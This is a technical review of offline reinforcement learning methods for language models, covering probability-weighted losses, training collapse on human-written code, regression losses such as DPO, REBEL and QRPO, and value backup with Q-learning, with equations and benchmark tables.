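*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly updates from right and wrong solutions oppose each other on three datasets. The opposition was much stronger on long mathematics solutions than on chat responses or one-word film ratings. On mathematics, the gradients from wrong solutions were also consistently larger. If right and wrong solutions share a correct step and the wrong ones have larger gradients, training makes that step less likely.

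Their starting point is the probability-weighted loss with the geometric mean. Each solution has a score R of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the training direction is

R · π(y|x)^(1/T) · ∇log π(y|x) / T

The weight on a wrong solution falls as the solution becomes less likely, but only after the penalty has lowered the probability of the whole solution, including its useful steps. Future Policy Approximation bases the weight on the solution's predicted future probability instead of its current one, so the weight falls sooner.

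For each recorded solution, the method first computes the logits of the current model, h, and of the reference model, h_ref. It then extends the change between them:

h_future = h + λ · (h − h_ref)

Applying softmax to these logits gives a predicted probability for each recorded token. The method replaces π(y|x)^(1/T) with the geometric mean of these probabilities. It treats this weight as a constant, so the gradient still comes only from the current model. The reference logits can be computed once and stored, because neither the reference model nor the data changes.

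Suppose a wrong token and its only alternative both started at a probability of 0.5, and the wrong token has fallen to 0.4. With λ = 2, its predicted probability is 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or about 0.23. If this were the whole solution, the penalty would be weighted by 0.23 instead of 0.40. A right token that had risen from 0.5 to 0.6 would get a weight of 0.77.

The prediction assumes that training keeps moving the logits in the same direction. Oh and colleagues checked this by predicting the policy at 20,000 steps from a checkpoint at 5,000. The KL divergence between the two policies was 12.69 nats, and extrapolating from the earlier one with λ = 2 reduced the divergence to 0.67 nats.

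For training data, they sampled eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Right solutions only | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
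| Plain probability-weighted loss | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| Future Policy Approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, most of the improvement came from training on wrong solutions. The plain loss beat training on right solutions alone by 5.5 points, and Future Policy Approximation added another 5.5. Llama's scores hardly changed with any method. On three code benchmarks, Future Policy Approximation beat the plain loss by only 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.4 for Llama.

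Further tests on Qwen3-4B-Base support the explanation based on wrong solutions. Using the predicted weights only for wrong solutions raised the average from 46.3% to 47.9%. Using them only for right solutions reduced it to 18.6%, because the uncontrolled penalties lowered the probability of the right solutions and the method then predicted a further fall. Halving every penalty gave 45.1%, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

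A KL penalty came closer to Future Policy Approximation, averaging 48.4%, which was 3.4 points lower. Almost two thirds of that gap comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, where the KL penalty scored 76.6% and Future Policy Approximation scored 91.6%. On the other six benchmarks, they averaged 43.7% and 45.1%, respectively. In a longer run, accuracy with the plain loss dropped clearly at around 14,000 steps, while Future Policy Approximation stayed fairly stable.

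### Learning from programs that people wrote

In those experiments, the model learned from its own solutions. Two studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt instead used CodeNet, a large collection of people's submissions to programming problems and their recorded results. Both used leave-one-out advantages with the −log p penalty and trained on a single GPU.

Programs scored 1 if they passed all their tests, −0.1 if they failed a test, −0.5 if they exceeded the time limit, and −1 if they didn't compile. Programs that crashed scored −0.6 in the May 2026 study and −0.5 in the September one. Both studies trained on groups of four programs for the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each group.

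In May, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They kept at most 50 correct programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and on APPS+, whose problems have three levels of difficulty:

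| Training | 0.5B, introductory | 0.5B, interview | 7B, introductory | 7B, interview | 7B, competition | 0.5B, MBPP | 7B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 36.2 | 64.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.94 | 1.87 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 35.0 | 63.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.06 | 0.12 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 37.4 | 64.4 |
| Standardised advantages | 0.07 | 0.59 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 39.4 | 64.0 |
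| Exponential advantages | 1.67 | 2.15 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 35.0 | 64.4 |

Plain fine-tuning was best on introductory problems for both models. For the small model, it was far better than either method with negative weights on all of APPS+. On harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did best with standardised advantages, which nearly doubled its success rate on competition problems.

The exponential version sets each weight to exp(a), where a is the standardised advantage. Because all the weights are positive, this method is exponentially weighted likelihood, and it trains the model to imitate incorrect programs too, but less strongly. It worked best for the small model on interview problems but lowered that model's MBPP score. Negative updates helped mainly where the model could already write working programs.

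In September, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, tested six models from three families on 8,321 programs for 609 problems. They used standardised advantages and trained for ten epochs. These are their MBPP results at the best learning rate for each model:

| Model | Before training (%) | Best (%) | Epoch of best | After ten epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
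| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 0% in the September study but 36.2% in the May study. In the examples that Anand and colleagues print, the untrained model repeated the task and then produced unrelated words instead of a program. Much of its 48-point gain may therefore come from learning to write a program at all. Plain fine-tuning might also have taught this, but the September study did not test it. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain from 64% to 79% is harder to explain this way, since its starting score was the same in both studies.

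### Collapse and when to stop

At the learning rate that gave its best result, Qwen 0.5B scored 0, 17, 46, 48, 38, 9 and 0% after each of its first seven epochs. It recovered to 16% in the eighth epoch and fell to 0% again in the ninth. At the smallest learning rate, one fifteenth as large, it stayed at 0% throughout.

Anand and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the two parts of the loss, the advantages and the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens. The variance of the advantages stayed constant throughout training, as expected with fixed scores and groups that always contained a correct and an incorrect program. The variance of the log-probabilities changed much more. It ended below 0.12 in runs with learning rates of one millionth or less, but reached 3,224 and 4,095 by the end of two runs that collapsed to 0%. The −log p penalty should produce such large variances,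 since it keeps pushing a token's logit down after the token has become very rare.

Another warning sign is the logit gap, the difference between the highest logit at a position and the logit of the recorded token, averaged over a program. The gap started near zero for every model, so the models usually ranked the recorded token at or near the top. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that training on human code starts out close to on-policy. This is weak evidence for whole programs, because small gaps at each token can add up to a large difference in probability over hundreds of tokens.

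The gap then grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for incorrect ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a sharp rise in the gap for incorrect programs coincided with the collapse. But in the best runs, variance also started low and rose as performance improved, so stopping training at the first increase would lose most of the gain.

Anand and colleagues recommend early stopping but give no numerical threshold, so a trainer has to compare each run with its own starting point. Before training, the trainer can set aside some scored responses and record their average log-probability, its variance across tokens and the logit gap, separately for right and wrong responses. These measurements don't require generating new text, so the trainer can repeat them many times per epoch. Waiting until the end of an epoch may be too late, since Qwen 7B performed best after its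 first epoch.

The trainer should also save checkpoints and test the model's own answers on a separate validation set. If the validation score falls twice in a row, the trainer should stop and keep the best checkpoint. Stopping earlier makes sense if correct responses have become less likely than at the start, the variance is climbing quickly and the validation score has stopped improving. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the final benchmark, as the September table does, somewhat inflates the best scores.

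Training on new data can keep improving a model for a while. Anand and colleagues took a checkpoint of Qwen 0.5B that scored 42% and continued training it on different programs for the same problems. The logit gap returned to nearly zero at the start of the new run. The score rose to 46% after one epoch but had fallen to 1% by the tenth.

### A 32-billion-parameter model

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, used the plain probability-weighted loss on a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, that they had already fine-tuned on 666,000 worked solutions. This model wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult mathematics questions, and another model checked them. Filtering left 14,512 right answers and 15,703 wrong ones. Training lasted 800 steps, or about 3.4 passes over the data, with an initial learning rate of one millionth.

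Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 one. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about 1.6 and 0.4 problems. Average answer length also grew, from about 22,500 to 30,600 tokens and from 26,000 to 39,800. Lu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came on questions that required long reasoning.

The results show that negative updates can work at this scale when the model is already strong and training is short. It's unclear how much the wrong answers contributed, because Lu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the right answers alone. They expect the quality of the best recorded answers to limit what offline training can achieve. They recommend offline training for refining models that already perform well.

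### What a filter changes

With positive weights, removing one response leaves the weights of the others unchanged, unless the baseline depends on it. With leave-one-out advantages, removing a response changes the baseline for every other response in its group. The table shows a group of four programs scored as in the Darmstadt studies:

| Result | Score | Advantage in full group | Without the program that doesn't compile | Without the correct program |
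|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 1.0 | 1.53 | 1.30 | – |
| Fails a test | −0.1 | 0.07 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Exceeds the time limit | −0.5 | −0.47 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | −1.0 | −1.13 | – | −0.70 |

In the full group, training slightly raises the probability of the program that fails a test, because the average of the other three scores is lower. Dropping the program that doesn't compile makes training lower that probability. Dropping the correct program instead leaves only failures, and the model learns to imitate two of them.

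*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports this failure in practice. Nearly all the examples came from a sampler designed to find bad text, and the baseline was their average score. The model quickly learned to write text that was bad, though not the worst. A higher baseline helped, and one option is the average score of the model's ordinary responses.

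It is safest to compute the baseline from all the scored responses to a prompt before applying the filter. If the filter then removes some wrong responses, positive weight will exceed negative weight and training will stay closer to the data. Removing right responses instead will make negative weight exceed positive weight, which is dangerous with the −log p penalty.

Fixed scores of 1 and −1 prevent the change of sign, but the balance between rewarded and penalized answers can still shift. To keep the model from learning that longer is better, Lu and colleagues discarded right answers longer than 48,000 tokens but kept wrong answers of any length. If a question's only right answer was over that limit, the question would contribute only penalties.

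An unbalanced filter can still work if the penalty on wrong solutions fades. Over repeated rounds of training in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, one version kept only the first right solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. It reached 79.6% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 75.4% for a random selection. The filter helped less in the early rounds on harder problems, where the model had few right solutions to spare.

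## Fitting the model's probabilities to the scores

The plain offline policy gradient can keep lowering the probability of a bad response because its loss has no stopping point. The formula for the ideal policy π* provides one by giving the exact probability each response should have. Training can then be a regression in which the model's probabilities are the predictions and the scores determine the targets.

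### A target for every response

Taking the logarithm of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − β · log Z(x) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The right side measures how much more or less likely the response should become. The left side depends only on the score and on one constant per prompt. Putting the model in training in place of π* and squaring the difference between the two sides gives a loss that works on single scored examples:

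L(π) = Σ { r − β · log Z − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }²

In the running example at β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.695, and the targets are:

| | Score | Score − β log Z | Target for π/π_ref | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.595 | 0.0026 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.295 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.05 | 0.209 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.205 | 7.7 | 0.774 |

The gradient pushes log π(y|x) in proportion to the gap between the target and the current value. When training starts from the reference model, the log-ratio is zero, so the first pushes are proportional to the numbers in the third column. The push on A shrinks as A becomes less likely and reaches zero when A's probability is 0.0026 times its starting value. If the probability falls further, the push changes sign and raises it again.

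The equation holds for each response separately, so the number of copies in the data doesn't change a response's target, whereas under weighted likelihood, doubling the copies of A doubles its weight. The trainer also doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, only those of the current model and the reference model. But if the model can't meet all its targets at once, the most frequent responses in the data influence the fit most.

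### Why Z is the obstacle

An error of e in β · log Z multiplies or divides every target probability for the prompt by exp(e/β), so a smaller β requires a more accurate constant. If the trainer used the average score, 0.39, instead of 0.695, the four target probabilities would add up to 21, which no policy can satisfy. If the trainer used 0.9, they would add up to 0.13, and the other 87% of the probability would have to go to responses outside the data.

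Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so we can estimate it by averaging over a sample of them. This estimate can be unreliable because a few rare, high-scoring responses can contribute most of the total. Matrenok and colleagues calculate the error for normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, and find that the estimate becomes reliable only when the number of samples is well above exp(σ²/β²). For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

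This case is extreme because the scores have no upper limit and their standard deviation is ten times β. Estimation is much easier with bounded scores. Even so, eight samples in the running example would miss D 43% of the time, and the estimate of β · log Z would then typically be 0.1 to 0.2 too low, making every target three to seven times too high.

### Taking differences between two responses

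Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · { log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] }

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits this equation by minimizing the squared error. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios of D and C should differ by 2, and those of D and A by 8.

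DPO uses the same equation when there are no scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), the same model that underlies most reward models. They substitute the right side of the equation for the difference in scores and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss is

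−log σ( β · { log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] } )

If many people compared the same pairs, a trainer could estimate the size of each gap from their choices. Under the assumed model, a gap of 0.8 gives a win rate of 69%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 55%. But a trainer who already has scores usually labels the higher-scored response as the winner, which discards the size of the gap.

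This conversion also removes the stopping point. If the same response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the two log-ratios move apart. The gradient includes a weight that shrinks as they separate, and Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight shrinks slowly, falling only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time the log-ratios of D and C differ by 2, where REBEL would stop.

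REBEL uses the size of the gap between two scores, but neither method uses their absolute level. For the pair C and D, REBEL's loss is zero whenever D is 3.7 times as likely as C. The model could give D a probability of 77% and C 21%, as π* does, or it could give D 3.7% and C 1%, with the rest going to unscored responses. Matrenok and colleagues argue that this is why pairwise training often lowers the probability of both responses.

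Gao and colleagues designed REBEL to run in rounds. After each round, the current model becomes the new reference model and generates new responses, although one response in each pair may come from a fixed dataset. The method becomes offline if it stops after the first round and uses only recorded pairs.

### Learning or estimating log Z

Direct Reward Optimization, the squared-error method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network, V(x), to predict the unknown constant β · log Z(x). The language model and V minimise the same loss, with V(x) in place of the constant. One scored response per prompt is enough, because V can generalise from one prompt to another. Errors in V bias the result, as do errors in the baseline in the offline policy gradient. Versions that apply the equation to each token need an estimate like V(x) for every partial text.

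Richemond and colleagues tested Direct Reward Optimization on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using a fixed set of scored chat responses. They compared it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and doesn't estimate a separate Z for each prompt. A judge model chose the Direct Reward Optimization responses 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. KTO's labels showed only whether each score was above the batch average, so it may have done worse partly because it lacked the scores themselves. The second network takes extra computing resources, but sharing one network lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5% in a shorter run.

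Another approach is to estimate the constant before training. A*-PO, the method of Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, samples eight responses to each prompt from the reference model and averages exp(r/β). So few samples can suffice because the scores are 0 or 1. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, then

Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

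When β is small compared with 1 and p isn't tiny, β · log Z is close to 1 + β · log p. At β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.93 for p = 0.5 and 0.70 for p = 0.05, so even a rough estimate of p is useful. The estimate fails when all eight responses are wrong. Brantley and colleagues found that dropping such prompts cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy on MATH500.

The main A*-PO experiments used β = 0.5 to compute the constant but β = 0.001 for the regression. For a prompt with p = 0.5, this gives a constant of 0.72, whereas the correct value at β = 0.001 is 0.999. The loss is therefore lowest when each correct response becomes e²⁸³ times as likely, although doubling its probability would make the model always right. No policy can meet this target, so the constant works more like a high baseline than a partition function. Correct responses start with a weight of 0.28 and wrong ones with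 −0.72. On a fixed dataset with equal numbers of each, the negative weights would dominate, which is the unstable case in Huo and colleagues' analysis. A*-PO limits this risk by drawing new responses from the current model throughout the regression, so it isn't an offline method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 76.2% on MATH500 in 11 hours, compared with 73.2% in 20 hours for GRPO.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) brings the regression closer to offline training. In its method, OAPL, an older copy of the model writes several responses to each prompt and also serves as the reference model. The trainer estimates Z from the scores of the responses to each prompt. It then updates the copy to the latest weights and discards the old data. In the code experiments, the model could make about 400 updates between these refreshes. The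 trained model matched DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO, on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, and its training used about a third as many generated responses.

This is good evidence that the regression still works with old data. But each refresh also changes the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model could improve by training on one fixed dataset.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

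Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, gives Z a known value by replacing each score with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher.

If no two responses have the same score, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, 30% of responses are at or below the 30th percentile, and the same is true of every other percentage. The average that defines Z is then a simple integral:

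Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

This value is the same for every prompt, whatever the original scores were. The loss is the squared error from before, with q in place of r.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202 and β · log Z is 0.770. A response at the 90th percentile has a target log-ratio of (0.9 − 0.770)/0.1 = 1.30, so it should become about 3.7 times as likely. For a response at the median, the log-ratio is −2.70, so it should become 0.07 times as likely. The table compares the targets for π/π_ref at two temperatures:

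| Percentile | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 77 | 1.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90 | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| 99 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

No target is higher than about 1/β, which limits the damage from a wrong score, much as a quantiliser does. At β = 0.1, the earlier answer E, whose false score gave it 98% of the probability under π*, could have at most about 0.1% under QRPO's target. Matrenok and colleagues note that the target policy is similar to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, or the best of 11 at β = 0.1.

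A small β can make even the better responses in the data less likely. In the same table, training at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the top 23% of the reference model's responses, but at 0.01 it does so for only the top 5%. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on recorded pairs, the better responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the better ones became more likely and the worse ones less likely. At 0.01 and below, both became less likely. The model could still improve, because reducing the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones shifted probability towards even better responses that weren't in the data. But nothing in the loss controls where that probability goes, and in some runs performance rose quickly and then collapsed.

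A safer way to move far from the starting model is to train in several rounds with a larger β, each time replacing the reference model with the newly trained one and collecting new responses. If the scores stay fixed, N rounds at β lead to the same ideal policy as one round at β/N.

### What quantiles lose

A quantile shows how a response compares with the reference model's other responses, but not whether it is good. A to D and the second prompt's poor answers get the same quantiles, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, just as they get the same standardised scores. QRPO therefore trains the model towards an answer that scores 0.09 as strongly as towards one that scores 0.9.

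Quantiles also distort the gaps within a prompt. D's score is 0.2 higher than C's, but its quantile is only 0.1 higher, because few reference responses score between them. A trainer can reshape the quantiles with any increasing function f, for example to favour the very best responses more strongly, and calculate the new Z as the integral of exp(f(q)/β) from 0 to 1. But the same function applies to every prompt, so it can't restore the difference between a prompt with good answers and one with only bad answers.

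When there are only a few distinct scores, the formula for Z is wrong. Every response in a tied group gets the quantile at the top of that group, so the quantiles are no longer evenly spread. In the running example, with β = 0.1, the formula would give four target probabilities that add up to 1.9. With scores of 0 and 1 and a success rate of 50%, every correct response has a quantile of 1, so the formula would make each one ten times as likely and their total probability would be 500%.

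Matrenok and colleagues derive a correction for cases with fewer than about ten possible scores. The trainer counts how often each score occurs among the reference responses and replaces the integral with a sum. With this correction, the correct responses in the 50% example would have a total probability of 99.3%. Matrenok and colleagues leave experiments with it to future work.

Using quantiles removes the need for 10⁴⁰ samples, but a quantile estimated from a few samples is still noisy. With n reference responses, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), or 0.067 for q = 0.9 and n = 20. Dividing by β makes this an error of 0.67 in the target log-ratio at β = 0.1, which is a factor of about two in the probability ratio. At β = 0.01, the error is 6.7, a factor of about 800.

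### Results on code and chat

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with other methods on LeetCode programming problems. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned it on correct solutions supplied with the dataset. The resulting model wrote 20 solutions to each training problem. QRPO used their test results to compute quantiles, and the other methods learned from pairs of the same solutions. Among these was SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and needs no reference model. The table gives the average percentage of test cases passed on two sets of problems, one for choosing settings and one for the final test:

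| Training | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| Then SimPO | 28.0 | 22.3 |
| Then REBEL | 30.1 | 26.1 |
| Then DPO | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Then QRPO | 31.6 | 32.7 |

QRPO had the best test result, but its lead over DPO is uncertain. The validation and test sets each have just over 110 problems, the two methods tied on the validation set, and SimPO's score differed by 5.7 points between the sets. The authors also trained only one model for each setting. The low result for fine-tuning is weak evidence about filtering the model's own solutions, because the correct solutions did not come from the model.

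These results don't clearly show that the size of the score gap matters, since REBEL, which uses it, did worse than DPO, which discards it. On chat, after a tuning search of equal size for each method, QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four model-dataset combinations and tied for the highest in the fourth. It led the next-best method by at most 2.8 points.

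Matrenok and colleagues did find that the methods differed in length bias, the tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better. All the chat methods used the same reward model, whose developers had trained it to counteract this bias. For each trained model, the researchers compared the length of its responses with how much training had raised their probability. Under DPO and SimPO, the probability of longer responses had risen more. SimPO's responses were shorter on average than DPO's, but the trend was just as strong. QRPO and REBEL showed little or no such trend.

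They argue that converting the scores into preferences discarded the reward model's correction for length. Suppose a long answer beats a short one by 0.01 in half of all pairs, and a short answer beats a long one by 0.3 in the other half. Short answers score clearly higher on average, but they are preferred in only half of the pairs. The result for REBEL fits this explanation, since REBEL also trains on pairs but keeps the gaps between their scores.

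QRPO's result fits this explanation less well. On one of the two chat datasets, the researchers used a single reference response per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. The quantile recorded only whether a response scored at least as high as the reference, which also leaves out the size of the gap between scores. The lower length bias on that dataset must therefore have another cause, perhaps that QRPO compares each response with the reference model's own output instead of another response in the data.

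### How offline these methods are

QRPO needs scored responses from the reference model before training, but it generates no text during training. These responses are sampled only once, and the sampling can run in parallel. Scoring them requires a scorer that can rate new text, which rules out many datasets whose only scores are old user ratings. If the dataset already contains several scored responses per prompt from the reference model, they can be used both as training examples and to compute quantiles.

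| Method | Treatment of Z | Training example | New text needed | Uses the size of score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cancels it | Ranked pair | None | No |
| REBEL, first round | Cancels it | Scored pair | None | Yes |
| Direct Reward Optimization | Learns it | One scored response | None | Yes |
| QRPO | Knows it | One scored response | Before training | Only through quantiles |
| A*-PO | Estimates it | One scored response | Before and during training | Yes |

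The number of reference responses QRPO needs depends on which model wrote the training responses. When the reference model wrote them, performance kept rising as Matrenok and colleagues added reference responses. When a stronger model wrote them, one to three reference responses were nearly enough, because most of the training responses beat almost everything the reference model wrote. This also limits what QRPO can learn from such data, since training responses that beat every reference response all have a quantile of 1.

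### What a filter does to the targets

If the trainer calculates Z or the quantiles before filtering, the remaining responses keep the same targets. But the loss doesn't limit the probability of responses missing from the data, including those the filter removed. Suppose a filter drops A because it is bad and D because it came from a banned source. At β = 0.1, B and C keep their targets of 1.6% and 20.9%. The model could give the other 77.5% of the probability to A without increasing the loss, although A's target was 0.1% before filtering.

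Maximum likelihood lowers the probability of every response that isn't in the data, but a regression doesn't necessarily do so. In a regression, the responses that remain after others are removed may even have targets below their starting probabilities, especially when β is small, and the probability they lose may go to the removed responses. Keeping an unwanted response in the data with a low score is therefore usually safer than removing it. Under QRPO at β = 0.1, a response with a quantile of 0 should become about 2,200 times less likely. If that isn't low enough, a smaller β or an additional penalty is necessary.

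Calculating the constant after filtering causes a different problem. If scores are 0 or 1 and only correct responses remain, the estimate of β · log Z is exactly 1. Every target log-ratio is then zero, and the model learns nothing. Direct Reward Optimization can make a similar error because it learns V from the filtered data. If only C and D remain, in their usual proportions, V initially moves towards their average score of 0.77. Training then lowers the probability of C, whereas it would raise it if all four answers were kept, because V would start near 0.39.

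## Adding planning: learned values and search

Most of the losses so far imitate, reweight or suppress whole recorded responses, and they credit each step based on the trajectory that contained it. Planning instead estimates what a step could lead to, including continuations that followed similar steps in other trajectories. In training, a method can pass value estimates back from later steps to earlier ones and train the policy on the results. At inference, the model can use learned values to rank possible next steps, search several steps ahead, or revise a step before taking it.

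### Combining steps from different conversations

Suppose a customer's network card has stopped working and a support assistant has two steps in which to help. First it can ask for the error code, or it can tell the customer to reinstall the whole system, which takes two hours but also reveals the code. Then it can recommend a driver update, which fixes the fault, or a new card, which doesn't. A conversation earns 0.3 for sparing the customer the reinstallation and 0.7 for fixing the fault. The dataset holds equal numbers of two kinds of conversation:

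| First step | Second step | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the code | New card | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reinstall | Driver update | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best conversation would ask for the code and then recommend the update, scoring 1.0, but the data contains no such conversation. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the second kind, so the model learns to tell the user to reinstall every time and scores 0.7. A lower threshold keeps both kinds, and the model copies the bad steps as often as the good ones. Even if it chose its second step independently of the first, it would average 0.5, or 0.58 if training weighted each conversation by its raw score.

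Value backup starts from the end. Both conversations pass through the same situation, in which the assistant knows the code. From there the update is worth 0.7 and the new card nothing, so an assistant that chooses well can expect 0.7. Asking for the code is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, and reinstalling is worth 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. A policy that follows these values asks first, then recommends the update. In symbols, for a step a that leads from state s to state s′:

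Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ is 1 here. A smaller γ makes distant rewards count for less.

A learned value function doesn't always do this. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats two offline methods as standard for conversations. The simpler one, Monte Carlo regression, trains Q to predict the rewards that followed in the same trajectory. In the example, it would value asking at 0.3 and reinstalling at 0.7, so it would choose reinstalling, as the filter did.

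Filtering the data before value learning can destroy the benefit of learning values. If the trainer first drops conversations that score below 0.5, none of the remaining ones includes the request for the code, and the backup has nothing to combine. Failed trajectories therefore belong in the value function's training data, even when the policy shouldn't imitate them whole. *VLM Q-Learning* (Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps them and uses a learned critic to filter individual tokens. The model takes text and images as input, and a second output layer estimates the future reward after each possible next token. Training then skips the recorded tokens that, by the critic's estimates, would make the agent worse. This reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when the data is good, and still lets the policy learn from the useful steps of failed runs when the data is bad.

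### When two texts count as the same situation

The example depends on both conversations reaching the same state. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so a conversation in which the assistant asked for the code is in a different state from one in which the customer spent two hours reinstalling. If the value function treats the two states as unrelated, its only data on what follows the question is the recommendation of a new card, so it gives asking a value of 0.3. Asking gets the higher value only if the function predicts from the other conversations that an update would be worth more than 0.4 here too.

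Long conversations almost never repeat an exact state, as board games do, so recombination depends on how the network generalises between different prefixes. Shortening the state can help. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into subtasks and replaces the agent's history with a list of completed subtasks and a short summary of progress on the current one. Two runs that reached the same point by different routes can then give the value function nearly identical inputs.

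With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, their method scored 75.2 on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, and 97.0 on unseen household tasks in ALFWorld. An earlier hierarchical method that kept the full histories scored 65.1 and 74.8. But Zhen and colleagues also report that imitating expert runs in the new format beat earlier methods even without value learning, so much of the gain may come from the summaries.

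A summary can also merge situations that differ. Suppose the driver update works only on a freshly installed system. A summary that records only "error code known" leaves out whether the system is freshly installed, so the value backup will give a high value to a combination of steps that fails.

### Why Q-learning overestimates missing steps

Q-learning trains a network to satisfy the equation for Q above. For each recorded step, it computes the right-hand side from the network's current predictions, then moves the prediction for that step towards the result. Taking the largest Q(s′, a′) causes a problem because the maximum is over every possible next step, but the data contains only a few of them, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

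Suppose 100 possible next steps are all worth 0.5, and the network's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest prediction will be about 0.75. The backup passes it to the previous step, and if errors of the same size occur there, the next maximum will be about 1.0. After four backups the estimate is about 1.5, although no trajectory can score above 1. In online training, the agent would try the overrated step and score lower than predicted. As Grigsby and colleagues point out, offline Q-learning keeps maximising its own predictions and never collects the experience that would correct them. The problem is worse for text because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited.

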